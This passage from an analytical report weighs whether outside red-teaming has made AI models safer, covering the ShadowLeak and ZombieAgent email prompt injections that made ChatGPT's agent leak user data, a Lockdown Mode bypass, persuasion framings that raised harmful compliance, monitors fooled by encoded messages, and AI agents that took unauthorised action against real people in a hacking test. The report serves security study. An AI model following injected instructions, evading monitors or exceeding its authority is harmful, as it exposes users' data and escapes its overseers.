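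The two sides agree on much of what counts as defence. They disagree mainly about testing repairs, because a script that tests a repair can be close to an exploit. Anthropic has good reason for caution, since it can rarely tell from a request's wording whether a defender or an attacker wrote it. But this caution slows down honest programmers, and a determined attacker can still get help elsewhere.

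Neither side has measured the time involved. Someone could give security staff the same repair jobs with the old and new classifiers and compare how many they finish.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Radware (2025), a security company, found that an attacker could steal data from a ChatGPT user just by sending an email. Once ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read the email, it followed the attacker's instructions and sent private data from OpenAI's servers. The user didn't have to open the email, and their employer would see no trace of the leak on its network. Radware named the flaw ShadowLeak and reported it on 18 June 2025. OpenAI told Radware on 3 September, 77 days later, it had fixed the flaw.

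By the end of September, Radware had reported another attack, ZombieAgent. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding information to web addresses, because an attacker could use them to extract data. ZombieAgent extracted data without breaking that rule, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* adds that the attacker could keep leaking a user's later conversations and spread the attack to other people. OpenAI patched ZombieAgent on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

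OpenAI's September fix blocked one way for data to get out, but the model still followed instructions from strangers. OpenAI had handled Rehberger's spyware in much the same way a year earlier.

One bypass doesn't show how often narrow fixes fail. Radware sells security products and had good reason to keep testing a feature it had already broken, and researchers rarely publish failed attempts to bypass a fix. The September fix also had some value, because the new attack took more work.

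A broader restriction can fail too. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts what the product can do to protect users' data. Researchers at the security company Check Point got past it through a gap in how ChatGPT handled pop-ups and could extract whole conversations. OpenAI patched the gap on 18 September 2026, according to a Korean news article, 송 (2026), *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*.

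Restricting access is still the most promising fix for leaks like these. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on harmful actions without error if someone lists the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action in advance and can stop it. Programmers can't list every sentence that might mislead a model, but they can permanently close the route that Lockdown Mode apparently left uncovered, because it is an ordinary software bug.

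### Can developers block a whole class of jailbreaks?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject Google's view that jailbreak fixes need long-term work, because they think some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. For instance, a developer could have a model write many variations on a known jailbreak and then train a classifier on them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make this claim in a single sentence. They don't say how many attacks such methods stop, how long the protection lasts or how many harmless requests they block. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, so the claim deserves some weight, but it is only an expert opinion.

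Anthropic built the new Fable classifier in less than three weeks, which supports their claim about speed. The classifier is weaker evidence that developers can block whole classes of jailbreaks, because the 99% figure covers only one technique. To test the broader claim, a developer could train a classifier on a handful of examples, pay skilled outsiders to beat it with related jailbreaks, and publish the outsiders' success rate and the rise in false alarms.

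Google may be thinking of making a model refuse a harmful request however someone words it. Nobody has solved that research problem, so Google is right that it will take a long time. Blocking a known family of jailbreaks with a classifier is a much smaller job, and Google could do that while the research continues.

### What Vassilev's proof shows

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out to prove mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, which might seem to support pessimists about fixes. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST, and IEEE Security & Privacy published the proof in May 2026.

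It builds on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev uses a later version of the argument, which is about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million As, but printing a million random letters takes a program about as long as the text. The proof then has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
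2. There are only finitely many programs of up to *n* bits, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that no program of up to *n* bits prints them.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one particular prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then prints that prompt.
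4. This program would be short, because writing down the number *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

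Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow directly from the four steps. The statement the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can also block a prompt without proving anything about it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every jailbreak, though it would be useless.

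For some bans, a filter must still either let some forbidden text through or block some allowed text. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce any text at all, a filter can avoid both errors only if some algorithm can always tell forbidden text from allowed text. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run. A filter that blocks every such program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

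Real models have length limits, so a perfect filter could in principle exist as an enormous list of forbidden texts. But Vassilev points out that even within these limits, there are too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

These results don't limit how rare or difficult successful attacks can become. Vassilev's proof doesn't give attackers a way to find a prompt that works, and he expects that adding rules against newly discovered prompts will make their task harder. Amer and colleagues show that their result doesn't set a minimum for a filter's average error rate in ordinary use. But they warn that a low average offers little protection if an attacker can choose the cases where the filter fails.

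If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and works with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At $1 per attempt, reducing *p* from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 raises the average cost of a success from $10 to $100,000, although the attack is still possible. According to NIST, Vassilev aims to raise the cost of new attacks beyond what attackers can afford. He recommends constant red teaming, regular guardrail updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

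An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, however, and can then reuse or share it until the developer blocks it. Making these jailbreaks hard to find therefore protects people only if developers also fix them quickly.

### How long repairs take

There are good records of how long companies take to fix flaws in ordinary software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), examined 1,417 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had passed to software companies. The initiative gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median repair took between 96 and 119 days. Because these medians are so close to the deadline, many companies probably work to it, which is an argument for giving AI developers deadlines too.

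The table compares these figures with some of the AI cases whose dates are public.

| Flaw | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|
| Software flaws at the Zero Day Initiative | Median of 96 to 119 days |
| Flaws in Google's Chrome browser that outsiders reported in 2026 | Median of 36 to 45 days |
| Chrome flaws whose reports name an AI system as the finder | Median of 16 to 26 days |
| Gap in Copilot's audit log | 44 days |
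| ShadowLeak | At most 77 days |
| ZombieAgent | 11 to 15 weeks |
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | At most three weeks |

The AI repairs look about as fast as the software ones, but four famous cases aren't a fair sample. Anthropic also had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because the government had taken its model offline. Reports that a company ignored, such as Barton-Cooper's to xAI, have no repair time, so they can't appear in the table.

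Lbath and colleagues also counted how many software reports led to a fix. Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the reports that finders had selected carefully, but 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers by November 2026, and they had fixed 165. The programmes differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports, so careful selection may not explain the gap.

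Fixes for ordinary software sometimes fail too. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which didn't fully remove the vulnerability. Software companies also have to get their patches installed, and in large organisations a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. A developer that hosts its own model can protect everyone using the hosted version at once, but not people who run a downloaded copy.

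No developer seems to publish the equivalent figures for jailbreaks: the median time from report to fix, the share of valid reports that lead to a fix, and the share of fixes that someone later bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for repair times, but those will mean little until developers agree on what counts as fixed. A developer could test the original jailbreak and some new variations before the repair, just after it and three months later. It could then publish the success rates and the change in false alarms without revealing the prompts. Marek would then know whether his framing, which used to work 70% of the time, now works 13% of the time or almost never.

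## Have outside findings made deployed models safer?

Suppose Marek tries his framing on the company's next model, and it works on 2 of 20 attempts instead of 14. The new model resists the framing better, but his report may not be the reason, because the company could have found the same weakness itself. The result also wouldn't show that fewer people are misusing medicines, since anyone who wants advice on misusing them can try another chatbot.

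Three questions therefore need separate answers. The evidence is fairly good on whether models have become harder to break, patchy on whether outside findings caused the change, and very thin on whether people have suffered less harm.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurements are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer a range of requests about biological misuse, using an already public attack. Doing the same with the later one took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer.

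The later system's safeguards made the attack about 40 times slower, but no less effective once it succeeded. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. These jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

People have described these results in very different tones. The UK government announced that "huge strides are being made", but acknowledged that every system was still vulnerable. In a talk the same month, Davies, whose team did the testing, said it was "a long way from cracking it". Both descriptions are defensible, because seven hours of expert work would put off most casual users but probably not an organised group with one skilled member.

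Progress has also been uneven. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The institute saw much less progress on models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove their safeguards. Even on well-defended subjects, some systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

### What an attack time can tell

Attack times depend partly on luck. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak, and a tester has the same small chance of succeeding in every minute of work. The chance that the second model takes at least *r* times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + *r*). For a 40-fold difference this is about 2.4%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the institute's result. For a fivefold difference it is one in six, so small gaps between single tests are weak evidence of a real difference. The institute presented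 its pair as an example, though, and it has studied more than 30 systems. A large gap is easier to find by chance among that many.

The institute doesn't name the two systems or say whether one company made both. If different companies made them, part of the gap may be due to differences between the companies rather than the six months between releases, since Davies found a tenfold difference among models of about the same age.

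Davies says his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A model that takes the team seven hours to break today might have taken days with last year's methods, so the raw times could understate progress. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Tools like this replace human hours with computing time, so a model could become quicker for a person to break even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

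An attack time also describes only the first person to succeed, not those who copy a published jailbreak.

### Results from 2026

The institute's newest published results are mostly about hacking. The table combines what the institute told Anthropic about Claude Fable 5 with what OpenAI reported about GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | What the institute's testers achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | A few hours |
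| Claude Fable 5 | Some steps of longer hacking tasks, but not whole tasks reliably | About two more days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, including some that worked on long tasks | Often within hours |

These times don't show that safeguards have weakened since the seven-hour result, which was about biology. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave the testers information that real attackers wouldn't have: the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors answers, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. The institute warned that its times for Fable 5 were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

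Other testers had much less success against similar safeguards. Anthropic ran a public bounty on Claude Opus 4.8 with nearly the same protections as Fable 5. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts succeeded on specific tasks, both simpler ones. According to SC Media, the firm Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, but this took five days and was against an earlier version of the safeguards.

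The bounty hunters couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or go back a step after being blocked, which partly explains their results. Skill probably explains much of the rest, since the institute's testers got further with single requests in a few hours than the public had in about 1,000. Hours of testing, such as the 9,000 that outsiders spent on GPT-5, are therefore weak evidence of how hard a model is to break.

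FAR.AI's work shows that a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on who attacks it and which company made it. The simple public techniques that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe produced universal jailbreaks for only two of the four leading models tested. They don't name the four, but FAR.AI's leaderboard shows a similar split, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the resistant models. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not those of the institute's experts.

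*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern in two Claude models. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three other models vote on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted after each refusal.

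### Persuasion and refusals

In July 2025, researchers at Wharton, a US business school, found that ordinary persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, could get models to comply with requests they should refuse. The technique takes no technical skill. The researchers later repeated the work in 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using requests that included help with making controlled drugs. According to an article in Knowledge at Wharton, persuasion raised average compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, a markedly weaker effect than in the first study. The article also reports that the odds of compliance more than doubled, although these two averages give slightly less than double.

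A weaker effect is good news only if models also rarely comply without persuasion. These models complied with more than a third of the requests without it, so many users would never need a trick. All three are smaller versions of their companies' best models, which may have stronger protection. Some framings still increased compliance sharply. When the researchers said that a request for steroid instructions came from "your sister" instead of an unknown woman, Claude Haiku's compliance rose from 6% to 66%.

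OpenAI's figures for its newest model show a larger improvement. In the jailbreak tests on hacking requests reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both models on biological requests without jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol, so part of the gain came from refusing more requests of every kind.

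The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes only a slight fall in the success rates of prompt injection attacks between April 2024 and July 2025, based on figures from the developers.

Together, these results make it very likely that the best-defended models have become harder to break, at least on the subjects their developers care about most. A typical deployed model may have improved much less.

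### From a finding to a fix

GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the clearest public examples of outside findings leading to changes. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute tried again. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, though the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Four private firms also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before release.

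The effects seem to have lasted into the next model. OpenAI retests old jailbreaks on new systems. When it tested Astra, previously reported hacking jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on ExploitBench, a set of known vulnerabilities in a browser component. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed, which makes this better evidence than a single retest of the original wording. But OpenAI doesn't say how many old jailbreaks it tried or how many came from outsiders, and its search for new techniques found more jailbreaks.

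Four private firms also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria may have changed since GPT-5.6 Sol, so this result may not show an improvement. For the earlier model, OpenAI first looked for forbidden answers on several examples. For Astra, it also describes measuring how much of the model's hacking ability survived the jailbreak, so an attack that counted as a finding in June might not have met the criteria in August.

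The institute has a similar relationship with Anthropic. Davies's examples of joint work on fixes include Anthropic's classifiers as well as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. These accounts come from the people who did the work, who all benefit if it looks useful. The institute has to justify its public funding, and the companies like to show that they cooperate with it.

### What would have happened without outsiders?

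OpenAI also found and blocked jailbreaks without outside help. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the early safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened those safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

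The institute's testers kept finding universal jailbreaks within hours, which is good evidence that outsiders added something to OpenAI's own search. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published the order of events, because the institute may have found some jailbreaks before the in-house team had finished looking.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method can give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's staff find 40 jailbreaks and outsiders independently find 20, five of which are already on the staff's list. Because a quarter of the outsiders' finds were already on the list, the list seems to contain about a quarter of all the jailbreaks, which suggests a total of around 160. The outsiders have added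 15, and about 105 remain undiscovered.

The overlap between the flaws found by outside researchers and those found by a developer's own testers could be used to estimate how many flaws a model has. The true number would probably be higher than the estimate, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws. Someone would also have to decide when a reworded jailbreak counts as new. But developers have both lists, so they could at least publish the overlap.

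### Inside testers and public critics

Testers with access can work before release, see which part of the safeguards stopped them, and speak directly to engineers who can change the system. Marek has none of these advantages. He would have to guess why his framing failed on six of his twenty attempts, and he might never reach anyone who could use the answer.

However, the institute's collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, so either company could end them. The public also learns mainly what the companies choose to report. To its credit, OpenAI reported that the institute broke GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, but it didn't say how many rounds or jailbreaks there were.

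People who only publish their findings can reach every developer at once, and others can check their work. Their effect is harder to trace. Newer models resisted the Wharton researchers' attempts at persuasion better than older ones did, but the researchers can't tell whether their first study led any developer to change its training. Fixed tricks almost always failed against the two Claude models, which suggests that developers learn from published attacks, though developers could also have produced similar examples with their own automated tools.

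Publishing alone has had mixed results in the cases where the dates are known. Anthropic reversed its decision on the data leak Rehberger found within days of his post. Microsoft left the gap in Copilot's audit log open for about a year after a researcher demonstrated it at a major conference. Publication probably works best when a flaw is easy to demonstrate, affects customers and embarrasses the company, and many AI flaws don't meet all three conditions.

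The two groups aren't entirely separate. The institute both advises developers and publishes its attack methods. In May 2026 it also agreed to work with Microsoft on testing safeguards, so the number of companies it works with is growing.

### What the gap between harms can explain

Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biology but ten minutes on other subjects. If greater intelligence alone made models more resistant to attack, both times should have risen. The gap suggests that the developer had built defences specifically for biology, such as a dedicated classifier.

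The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. In a competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). A model's greater intelligence can even help an attacker, for example if the model understands an encoded message but the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

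Some subjects are easier to protect than others, so effort isn't the whole explanation. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but many programmers need to find vulnerabilities. A company could put the same effort into both areas and still protect biology better.

The gap also doesn't show why companies made the effort. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Those tests measured what the models could do, not how easily outsiders could jailbreak them.

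Jailbreaks found by outsiders may still have contributed to the decision. A dangerous ability calls for new safeguards only if the existing ones are inadequate, and years of public jailbreaks had made it hard to deny that they were. Laws, large customers and fear of blame could also have influenced the decision.

A fairer test would compare two kinds of harm that a company considered equally dangerous, where outsiders had heavily attacked the safeguards against only one. If those safeguards improved much more than the others, outside testing would be a likely cause. On the current evidence, outsiders seem to have influenced how companies repaired particular weaknesses more than which harms they guarded against.

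### Has real harm fallen?

Most public information on misuse consists of individual cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Russian cybercriminals' use of jailbreaks and the reports about Boko Haram's training. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect many more cases but rely heavily on news reports. Such cases prove that misuse happens, but they can't show whether it is becoming more or less common, because nobody knows what share becomes public.

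Company records would help, but even a complete count of detected misuse could mislead. For example, if a company improved its detection while its user base grew, the count could rise even if its models had become safer.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Cases the company detects | 100 | 150 |
| Share of cases it detects | 10% | 20% |
| Actual cases | 1,000 | 750 |
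| Actual cases per million users | 10 | 2.5 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that detected misuse had risen by half, even though actual misuse had fallen by a quarter. Companies can only estimate the third row, since they don't know what they missed. Bengio and colleagues blame the lack of good data partly on the speed of development, which makes it hard for researchers to study safeguards under realistic conditions before the models and attacks change again.

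Attackers can also switch to other models. Modified versions of downloadable image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. Better safeguards on a hosted model may reduce misuse of that model without reducing total misuse. The institute found in 2026 that recent downloadable models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who can't break the best closed model may therefore only have to wait a few months for a downloadable model with similar hacking ability.

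The institute still thinks the delay is valuable because it gives people time to repair software or prepare for an attack. That is reasonable, but the benefit depends on whether defenders use the time, which attack success rates can't measure.

Counting cases can't show whether safeguards reduce the worst harms, because those harms are too rare. If safeguards cut the risk of a catastrophic attack from once in 50 years to once in 500, there would probably be no attack in the next few years with or without them.

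The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell sharply in January 2026, which is the closest thing to a measured reduction in harmful output. Victims, campaigners and governments had put pressure on xAI, so outsiders very probably helped cause the change. But the images came from a feature anyone could use openly, so the episode doesn't show that reporting hidden jailbreaks has similar effects.

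Outside testing can also cause harm. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Any estimate of the benefits of testing should subtract the harm from such incidents.

### Real repairs or mostly publicity?

Defenders of outside testing can point to GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside experts broke it repeatedly despite OpenAI's huge in-house search for flaws, and OpenAI used their findings to improve it. The old hacking jailbreaks then failed on Astra, which also refused far more jailbreak attempts. Defenders could add that nobody should expect a perfect model. If an attack that took ten minutes now takes a day, many would-be attackers will give up, even though the institute can still say it has broken every system.

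A sceptic would reply that OpenAI chose the testers, set the criteria and wrote the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary most people are likely to read, calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" without giving any figures. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade whose description includes "little external input". Most vendors' posts have no documented effect on a model, though they win attention for the vendor. If each round blocks fifteen jailbreaks but leaves a hundred, it may bring the company good publicity while barely hindering a skilled attacker.

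The first argument is more convincing when applied to the small group of experts who work directly with developers, and the second when applied to many of the findings that reach the news. A publicised finding can still be useful without improving the model, for example by helping a customer choose a safer product.

Better figures could settle much of this disagreement.

| Figure to publish | If outside testing works | If it mostly produces publicity |
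|---|---|---|
| Valid outside reports received, share fixed and time to fix | Quiet reports lead to fixes about as often and as quickly as publicised ones | Fixes come mainly after news coverage |
| Share of outside findings that in-house testers had missed | High | Low |
| Success of old jailbreaks and new variations on later models | Both fall | Only the original wording stops working |
| Time the same experts need on old and new models, with equal access | Rises | Stays about the same |
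| Estimated misuse per million users, adjusted for changes in detection | Falls after major fixes | Doesn't change |

The last row would be the hardest to fill in, and even a fall could have other causes. The third row should be the easiest, because OpenAI already tries old jailbreaks and their variations on new models. It would only have to publish how many it tried, how many came from outsiders and how many still worked.
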